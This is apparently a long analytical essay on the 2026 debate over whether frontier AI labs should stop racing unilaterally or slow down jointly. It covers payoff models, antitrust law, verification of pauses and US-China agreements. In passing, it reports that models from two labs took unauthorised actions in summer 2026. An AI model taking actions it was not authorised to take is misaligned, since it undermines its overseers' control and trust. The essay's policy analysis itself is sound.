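Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by doing their jobs badly, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that the same approach will work for much more powerful AI. Good results with current models are weak evidence that it will, because people can still correct these models after making a mistake and might not be able to correct more powerful ones.

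The AI Futures Project's reply, that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, rests on a different view of the research. Lifland writes that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. On this view, even a lab that trains and tests its models carefully is using methods that nobody has shown to be good enough, and using them more carefully won't change that.

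By Gan's figures, a shared rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months would lower the risk from 75% to 47%, while the 51-month delay that is best for their combined payoff would lower it to 6%. This result agrees with Lifland's view but isn't independent support for it, because Gan took the starting risk and the benefit of a pause from the AI Futures Project's example. A year could achieve far more if safety research is much more productive than the project assumes.

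One lab can't delay AI progress by years on its own when its closest rival is only months behind. If Lifland is right, a single lab's pause would end long before researchers had solved the problem, even if the lab used the time well. But if Amodei is right, a few months of good work could remove a large part of the danger from that lab's own models, and rivals could copy what it learned. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

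## Whether a lab that cannot stop the race should stay in it

If steps 1 to 4 are right, a lab can't halt progress by leaving the race. Step 5, that the lab should therefore stay in it, needs further premises, and critics dispute all of them. The dispute grew heated after Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* in October 2026. Both sides would prefer a global pause. They disagree mostly about how much safer a careful lab is than the one that would replace it and how much the careful lab's departure would help bring about a wider pause, neither of which anyone has measured.

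### What the argument for staying needs

The argument for staying rests on four premises:

- The lab is safer than the developer that would take its place.
- Its presence speeds up the race only a little.
- It will spend its lead on safety when the time comes.
- Stopping would not persuade others to stop.

The case for staying depends on whether a lab is more careful than the next one in line, though defenders of staying often imagine the least careful developer taking over. If Anthropic had stopped in late 2026, the next in line would probably have been OpenAI. The two companies have similar safety policies, and models from both took unauthorised actions that summer. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, concedes that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's. That is some evidence that Anthropic is the more careful of the two, though good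 behaviour in today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones.

Whether a lab's presence speeds up the race depends partly on how rivals respond to it. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, suspects that OpenAI would be less committed to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, if Anthropic were less committed to it. This is one protester's impression, but it fits the models in which teams take more care when they have fewer competitors. A lab that claims its example improves its rivals' safety practices can also hardly deny that its speed influences them.

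### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Vitalik Buterin treats SURA (stopping unilaterally and raising awareness) as advice to employees, but Alexander's definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, also covers companies and countries. Under that definition, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue. Its employees should quit, including those who work on safety. A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep racing. Alexander objects that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

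Alexander's own first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, which he calls Plan A. His second choice is for the companies that take alignment most seriously to arrange a pause among themselves. This belongs to Plan C, his name for everything short of a global pause. As Buterin describes it, Plan C has these stages:

1. The careful companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
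2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause together.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so a large share of good futures depend on Plan C. Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously. If SURA persuaded those people to leave, the remaining companies would be the ones least likely to use a lead for safety. He also thinks SURA makes Plan A less likely. He thinks it is sensible to work for the global pause while preparing for its failure.

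Mowshowitz calls the likely failure of Plan A the essay's strongest point. He accepts that SURA would ruin Plan C if everyone it addresses obeyed, but doubts that a few more departures would do any harm. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C. This reply works better for employees than for companies, because a lab with thousands of staff can lose 20 worried researchers and still carry out Plan C. If Anthropic closed its frontier programme, Plan C might lose its most important participant.

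Plan C also has a weakness, because it needs rivals to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic were so close in 2026 that neither could pause for long without falling behind unless the other paused too. They would have to agree just when winning seemed closest and each had the most to gain from cheating. Plan C fails along with SURA if rivals never slow down for one another, and if they would cooperate at that point, it is unclear why they couldn't do so sooner.

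### A break-even example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful lab is the first to build superintelligent AI and 30% if a rival is. If the careful lab stays in the race, it has an even chance of being first, so the risk is 25%. If it stops, a rival will be first, but the delay gives everyone more time for safety work, which lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

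Staying is therefore two points safer, as long as the choice has no effect on anybody else. But a wider pause would cut the risk by 20 points. Stopping is better only if it raises the probability of a wider pause by more than 10 points, for example from 15% to over 25%, because 10% of 20 points is the two points that the lab gives up by leaving. In general:

break-even rise = (p × d − w) / G

In this section, p is the lab's chance of being first if it stays, d is how much riskier a rival's victory would be, w is the value of the delay, and G is how much a wider pause would reduce the risk. The table varies some of these inputs, and its two risk columns assume no wider pause.

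| Assumption | Risk if the lab stays | Risk if it stops | Rise in the chance of a wider pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 25% | 27% | 10 points |
| The careful lab is only slightly safer (27% instead of 20%) | 28.5% | 27% | None |
| The careful lab is much safer (10% instead of 20%) | 20% | 27% | 35 points |
| Stopping buys no useful delay | 25% | 30% | 25 points |
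| Rivals also take more care once the lab has gone, worth 2 points | 25% | 25% | Any rise at all |
| A wider pause cuts the risk by only 10 points | 25% | 27% | 20 points |
| Alignment is nearly hopeless (90% or 95%; delay worth 1 point, wider pause 60) | 92.5% | 94% | 2.5 points |
| Alignment is fairly easy (2% or 6%; delay worth half a point, wider pause 2) | 4% | 5.5% | 75 points |

People who agree about the labs, the rivals and the politics can still disagree about whether a lab should leave the race, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless sees little benefit in the careful lab winning and an enormous benefit in a pause, so even a small chance of starting one justifies leaving. If they thought alignment was fairly easy, they would need to be almost sure that other labs would follow.

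Alexander makes a similar point. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is very unlikely to succeed, at least under Plan C; that racing uses up valuable time; that resignations help bring about a pause; and that racing to superintelligence in these conditions is wrong regardless of the results. The first three are inputs to the example, but the last isn't, because someone who holds it would refuse to race even if the calculation favoured racing. Mowshowitz shares some of these beliefs and is very unsure how hard alignment is. But he says SURA wouldn't necessarily be a bad idea even if all four were false, since there could be other reasons for it.

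The example counts only the danger from whichever lab arrives first. In Gan's model, each lab adds danger of its own, so the risk falls when one nearly stops, even without an agreement. If Gan's model is closer to the truth, the example makes staying look better than it is. The example also treats stopping as permanent. A lab that can resume if nobody joins, as Irving proposes, keeps more of its chance of being first, so it needs less confidence that others will follow to justify stopping.

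### Whether the lab would spend its lead

The 20% figure for the careful lab assumes that the lab does something useful with its lead. According to CA23, Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can still control, pause there for alignment research, and then continue. CA23 predicts that the pause would last less than a month at the current pace of the race. AI that speeds up research could let the company do much more in a month than was possible before. But rivals' progress would set the deadline, and the company would have to release its AI when time ran out, whether or not the research had succeeded.

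A lab also has to recognise the right moment to pause. Decker, who sides with Alexander, argues that this moment hasn't come, because there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. He thinks giving up a lead to pause over a model like Claude Fable 5.2 will later look as silly as OpenAI's fear of GPT-2. If he is right, a careful lab should keep its lead until it has a model that warrants a pause.

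However, Decker also argues that nobody will ever know whether they have solved alignment, since people will depend on AI systems to check other AI systems and can't prove that any of them are honest. He concludes that a pause until alignment is solved would never end. The same problem weakens the case for saving the lead for later. A lab that can't tell whether its AI is safe will find it hard to know when to stop, and will be under commercial pressure to decide that it doesn't need to stop yet.

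The lab's promises are some guide to what it will do, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause in a close race. An outsider who puts the risk from a careful lab at 20% is therefore trusting the judgement of Anthropic's leaders more than any rule that binds them.

### Whether walking out would persuade anyone

The chance that others would follow is the input with the least evidence. No leading lab has closed its frontier programme in protest, so the nearest evidence is from individuals. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit major labs and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, also thinks a resignation can be influential, especially if several employees resign together, and says it does far more than turning down the job. Halberstadt advises people to take the job and state publicly, before starting, what would make them leave.

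A lab could do something similar by staying in the race and announcing the conditions under which it would stop, keeping its influence in the meantime. CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and governments listen to companies that build the most advanced models. When the heads of several labs called for a slowdown in September 2026, it was news partly because they had so much to lose from one.

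The influence a lab gains by staying in the race matters only if the lab uses it well. Raemon thinks a leading lab could have justified staying by arguing for measures strong enough to make the world safe, and that Anthropic has instead favoured mild regulation. If that is right, Anthropic is speeding up the race without getting the main political benefit of being in it. Its leaders would answer that only mild rules can pass. A lab that left the race would no longer have to worry about seeming unreasonable, but politicians might soon lose interest in it.

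Other labs might also stop for their own reasons. In a 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace pointed out that countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, although no agreement between them forbids it. She thinks people can coordinate simply because they have the same information and interests, or because a practice comes to seem shameful. If a company gave up a trillion-dollar business because it thought the product was too dangerous, governments and its rivals' employees would have strong evidence of the danger. But human cloning never had a business that large behind it, or dozens of companies already selling it.

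### When racing does not pay even for the racer

The discussion so far has assumed that the lab chooses on behalf of the whole world. Grace asked whether racing is even in a selfish player's interest. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes all 10 units the other owns. This is an ordinary arms race, in which each player is better off building whatever the other does.

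Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose everything. If that chance is x, her payoffs work out as follows:

building when the other doesn't = 9 − 20x, compared with 0 for not building

building when the other does = −1 − 10x, compared with −10 for not building

If x is below 45%, a player should build regardless of what the other does. If x is above 90%, a player should never build. Between 45% and 90%, a player should make the same choice as the other, which makes the game a stag hunt. Grace used 50%, so her example is a stag hunt.

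Surveyed AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, well below the lower cutoff of 45% in Grace's game, so with her original numbers AI would be an ordinary arms race. She notes that those numbers are made up and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building. If losing everything counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower cutoff falls to about 8%, and a player who thinks the risk is 10% should refrain if the other player does. The upper cutoff stays at 90% because, in this game, a second builder adds no danger once the first has decided to build. If a second builder did add danger, players would have less reason to follow a rival into the race.

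Grace also gave a case in which a player should go as slowly as possible even though the rival is racing at full speed. In this case, AI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival is somewhat more likely than the player to misuse a victory. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, compared with 50% for one who puts everything into speed. But half of that player's safety work still benefits the rival, and this benefit is worth more than the lost chance of victory. On a simple reading, that work would cut the chance of doom from 7% to 3.5%.

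This suggests that a lab could leave the frontier and become a safety research company, an option the debate over SURA tends to leave out. In the break-even example, stopping would be as good as staying if the lab's published work lowered the risk from the winning rival by two points, before counting any effect on a wider pause. The lab might struggle to do that work without frontier models to study, and it would need a source of money other than selling them.

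In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion about states. Supporters of racing expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough superiority to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and a hurried leader might lose control of its AI. In their revised payoffs, a country gets 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races.

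They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is right in a strict sense because a country whose rival refrains does equally well either way. But on these payoffs racing is never worse, and it is better if the rival races. Restraint is the better choice only if it makes the rival less likely to race. For example, if the rival refrains 70% of the time when the country refrains and 40% of the time when the country races, restraint is worth 2.1 and racing 1.8. If the rival refrains equally often in both cases, racing is worth more.

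Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that influence is essential. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists. Racing also convinces the other side that it has to race, so believing in a race can create one. They wrote in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, pointing out that governments were investing relatively little and that researchers still moved freely between labs and countries. That describes governments at the time better than it describes American companies in 2026, which had been competing hard for years. A company that refrains from racing now would have to persuade its rivals to stop, which is harder than never provoking them.

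### The lesser evil

Buterin's main objection to Plan C is moral. Alexander himself once argued that people should prefer methods that work better for the side that is right, such as reasoned debate, over methods that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks racing is the second kind of method, because any group can decide that it is the good one and must build powerful AI first, and groups with bad values can follow the plan as well as groups with good ones. He also thinks that in most conflicts each side has good reasons to believe it is right, so a rule like this makes the world worse if everyone adopts it.

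Alexander replied that his first two choices are both the kind of bargain Buterin wants. He rejects only the idea that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander dislikes much about both American parties but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out mid-campaign. He thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to do so alone. He hates Twitter but stays on it to avoid leaving it to bad people.

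In most of these cases, the better side would do less harm than its rival if it won, and it doesn't endanger everyone by taking part. A frontier lab might endanger everyone by taking part. The nuclear comparison is the closest, because an accident or a war could kill people on every side. But a country keeps its weapons partly to deter others from using theirs, whereas a careful lab doesn't prevent a rival's AI from going wrong merely by having its own. It would have to use its AI to defend against the rival's, as Amodei hopes to.

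Pace offers different comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government defeats the cartels' plot, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too? In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, so that it can seize power before a worse country does.

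Pace's cases show why good intentions don't give a group the right to risk other people's lives. But they put the reader in the position of a government that can stop both groups and has already stopped the worse one. They therefore support strict treatment of every lab by anyone with power over all of them. They are less useful for deciding what a lab should do while no government is restraining its rivals, which is the situation Alexander has in mind. Pace's last case is closer to that situation. In it, an employee's safety-minded company starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that it has better people than its competitor. Most readers will feel that the employee should quit, but Alexander would first want to know what happens to the competitor's device.

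### "Someone else will do it"

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before AI companies used it. In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work and hears of a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without his scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this view leaves out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do when they decline.

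Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bowl, each clearly leaves one person hungry. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover argued that it would be absurd to conclude that no bandit did any harm, and that each is responsible for a share of the total harm.

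Glover's bandit example is a good answer to a lab that considers its own contribution to the danger too small to matter, but a weaker one to a lab that expects a rival to take its place, since a villager gains nothing if another bandit takes the bean instead. Halberstadt relies on this kind of replacement in arguing that if a worried engineer turns down an alignment job, someone equally good who doesn't care about extinction will take it. That is plausible for one job with many applicants, but less so for a whole frontier lab, because only a few companies could replace one and each would need time.

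Whether rivals would replace a lab that stops also depends on what they expect each other to do. Suppose three labs would each stop if they thought the other two would, but each expects the others to continue. All three then continue, and each lab's excuse that the others won't stop is true only because the others accept the same excuse. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. On that view, the three labs act wrongly together, even though none could have prevented the outcome alone.

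A lab might reply that it controls only its own decisions, and that at least one rival would continue even if no lab used the others as an excuse. If so, the excuse isn't circular. But the lab should then say which rival it means and how far behind that rival is. "The others would continue" is a much stronger defence if it refers to a company whose leaders have dismissed the danger than to one whose chief executive has publicly asked for a slowdown. A lab that relies on this defence also has a duty not to make its rivals more likely to continue, for instance by telling investors and governments that nobody can ever stop.

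### Staying in while building the brakes

Some people inside the labs accept much of the case for slowing down and stay anyway. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety work takes time, even when AI does most of it, and that people may at some stage have to hold back the next system until they can build it safely. He argues that anyone who admits this possibility but opposes all restraint has in effect decided that "our plan is to die" if that stage comes.

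Carlsmith therefore wants people at least to gain the ability to slow down, which he calls building the brakes. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would already be using them a lot. He has more doubts about whether slowing down is feasible than about whether it is right in principle. Chips come from a few suppliers, which makes them relatively easy to control, but research into better algorithms is hard to monitor. He also worries that restraint could concentrate power in a few hands, give ground to authoritarian governments or cause a political backlash. He still concludes that people should try hard.

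Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is much less worried about stopping too much. She thinks the harm from overregulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little regulation, and that a society which paused AI would be very unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the fear of never restarting to a burning man refusing water because he might be cold afterwards. Her argument is persuasive for a worldwide pause, but it doesn't apply to a single lab, which can lose its staff, chips and customers to competitors and may never get them back.

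A lab can leave the race later but can't easily return once it has left, which gives it one more reason to stay for now. Each new spending commitment weakens that reason by making it harder to leave. With hundreds of billions of dollars already promised and shareholders who expect growth, Anthropic would find it much harder to leave in 2028 than it would have in 2023.

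## What changes when several developers slow down together

When rivals agree to slow down together, premise 3 is false for them. Premise 2 is also much weaker, because the companies best able to do what one leaves undone are in the same agreement. Premise 1 can still be true, but it matters less, because labs that are nearly level can all slow down without any falling behind the others. The original argument then applies to the first developer outside the group, which can keep going and eventually set the frontier itself.

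### The first developer outside the group

Suppose lab A leads, lab B is one month behind, C is three months behind and D is seven. If every developer outside the pause keeps its pace, a long joint pause delays the frontier by the gap between A and the closest developer that hasn't joined.

| Labs that pause | First developer outside | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 month |
| A and B | C | 3 months |
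| A and C | B | 1 month |
| A, B and C | D | 7 months |

C's participation adds no delay unless B also joins, in which case it adds four months. A group that slows down instead of stopping causes the same delay, but over a longer time. If A, B and C work at half speed, D needs 14 months to catch up, and by then the frontier is seven months behind where it would have been.

A pause by OpenAI and Anthropic alone in October 2026 would have delayed the frontier very little, because Google had a model that matched OpenAI's best on the Artificial Analysis index. If every American lab had joined, the leading developer outside the pause would have been Chinese, probably four to eight months behind the American labs.

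### The attempts of 2026

AI companies and their staff made three prominent joint moves towards restraint in 2026, and none of them limits how fast anyone builds AI.

The first was the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories ask the government to help develop tools, but they promise nothing themselves, and a person could want the tools to exist without wanting to use them yet. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing the tools before the government got involved.

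In an essay of September 12, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, joint safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details "need working through". Altman said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too.

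Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Outside evaluators can report that a lab is moving too fast, but they can't make it slow down. By early December, the two companies had not announced a shared limit on how fast they develop AI.

The third was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor to check them and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed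 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, and the companies also aim to hold a board review by then. The commitments remain voluntary, the auditors have no set date to finish, and a company could meet every deadline while speeding up its research.

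Amodei's November essay came closest to proposing a real limit on the speed of AI development. The law he proposed would include a requirement that companies wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

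### Cheating and verification

Each company in a joint slowdown could gain by secretly continuing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation can collapse if rivals take too long to notice. The companies therefore need a limit that outsiders can check, but every kind of limit is hard to check, for different reasons.

Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but the same chips can serve customers or train the next model. To enforce a cap on research compute, inspectors would need to see how the chips are being used. A rule blocking models above a certain capability level depends on tests that Anthropic has already found ambiguous. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable.

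A waiting period for new models requires a definition of "new". If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a lab could make many small improvements and argue that none qualifies. If it covers every improvement, evaluators have to follow the lab's daily work. That is a good reason to put evaluators inside the companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, though rivals may still not learn what the evaluators find.

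### Antitrust law

A joint slowdown could also be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including most agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement of this kind.

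Safety might not be a defence under antitrust law. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

The kinds of pause that carry the least legal risk are also the least likely to last. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself to stop, because it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. Verification and penalties for leaving would make a joint pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Having each lab sign a separate contract with the same auditor would be easier to defend legally than a joint pause, but could still work like an agreement between the labs.

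On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Separate public endorsements seem weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives the companies a reason to avoid discussing the details of a slowdown with one another.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to Huamani and Chan. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman is right about work a company can do alone, such as hiring evaluators, but a shared limit on speed requires the companies to agree on how much to hold back.

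In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing for a law to force a pause, but Congress hasn't passed one.

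### Whether a limit protects the leaders

A joint slowdown may also suit whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

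Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, in a post on X archived by the newsletter The Code. He wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would limit only the very best models and let companies that are catching up continue, which would hurt the leaders commercially.

That answer is reasonable if the rule works this way. Followers could catch up without moving the frontier, provided the limit applied to them once they did. But the leading labs would be even closer together when the limit ended, and the race could resume with more companies in it. A rule that slowed everyone equally would avoid this but preserve the leaders' advantage, as the critics fear.

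### The same argument between countries

If every American lab slows down, all three premises can apply again between countries: Chinese developers are close behind, they could eventually do the work American labs leave undone, and they may not slow down in response. Amodei accepts this limit, writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

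Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through spillover from the leader, which shrinks as the gap closes. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests. If the follower's own research speed is constant and it was keeping pace before the leader stopped:

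catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's rate of progress from spillover divided by its rate from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. The 12-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backwards from it and found that, in the full model, spillover would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. If Chinese labs depend less on American work than that, they would catch up sooner.

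The table shows Gan's estimates of the probability of a global catastrophe during the takeoff period.

| What the countries do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

An agreement adds little safety in the first year, though without one the leader uses up its whole lead. It matters more after that, because the follower overtakes a leader that pauses alone for longer than 12 months. These figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other's AI. If the follower instead continues to the same level and remains dangerous, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

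Slowing down at home can also raise global risk if the follower keeps racing. Gan finds this effect for two domestic rules, even though both reduce the risk from the leader's own AI. One caps the risk in any month, and the other makes labs wait before using new models for research, much like Amodei's waiting period. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, so the follower can catch up when its AI is already very capable. Gan assumes that the follower has been gaining safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader would at full speed.

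A very strict domestic rule could let a foreign follower take the lead. In Gan's model, a leader that puts at least 0.86% of its compute into capability research stays ahead, because a follower that catches up gets no more spillover and its own research is slow. If the leader puts in only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The shared rule that worked best for three labs in Gan's earlier model set research at 0.06%, which would let a foreign follower overtake even sooner.

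### How long an agreement could last

A longer pause therefore needs the follower to stop too, and Gan models this as a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if its rival finds out in time and restarts, both get 1. If p is the probability that the rival finds out in time:

value of cheating = 1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 3.2 − 2.2p

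If a country that cheats has more than about a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth less to it than the 2.5 it gets from cooperating. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, though a country that cheated anyway would still have up to about a 68% chance of success.

Inspections get harder as the pause goes on. Compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. A follower that cheats at the beginning needs 12 months to reach the paused frontier. If it cheats after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspections have to become more intensive to catch cheating in time, until they cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

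In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower commits to matching the leader's safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips should last longer, since growing compute shortens the time for a response.

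The exact dates mean little because Gan has no evidence for several of the payoffs and assumes that passing the paused frontier gives a cheating country a decisive advantage. In the same example, a leader that restarts on schedule after 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first. But the general problem is plausible, and governments that want a pause of several years can't rely on inspections designed for its first month.

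### A domestic slowdown or an agreement with China

Amodei thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat without waiting for China. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he wants to protect that lead with export controls. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and supports three bills that Amodei wants passed to restrain China.

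Lifland expects the work to take many years. A lead of 6 to 12 months, in Lifland's view, leaves time for only a small part of it, and the rest requires an agreement. Lifland estimates that even the 60- to 90-day waiting period could use up most of a six-month lead.

They disagree mainly about how much an extra year would improve safety. In Gan's table, a 12-month pause by the leader alone removes most of the danger but still leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe, which neither of them would call very small. This supports Lifland's view, though Gan's main inputs come from Lifland's organisation.

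Amodei also wants to coordinate with China. He thinks the easiest agreement would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

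If the United States paused first, as Lifland wants, China might be more willing to negotiate, but the pause would also shrink the lead that gives the United States time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. By limiting China's compute, export controls could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, but they might also make China less willing to sign one.

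The US and Chinese governments have taken only small steps so far. The White House agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump, after talks with Xi Jinping in November, said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.
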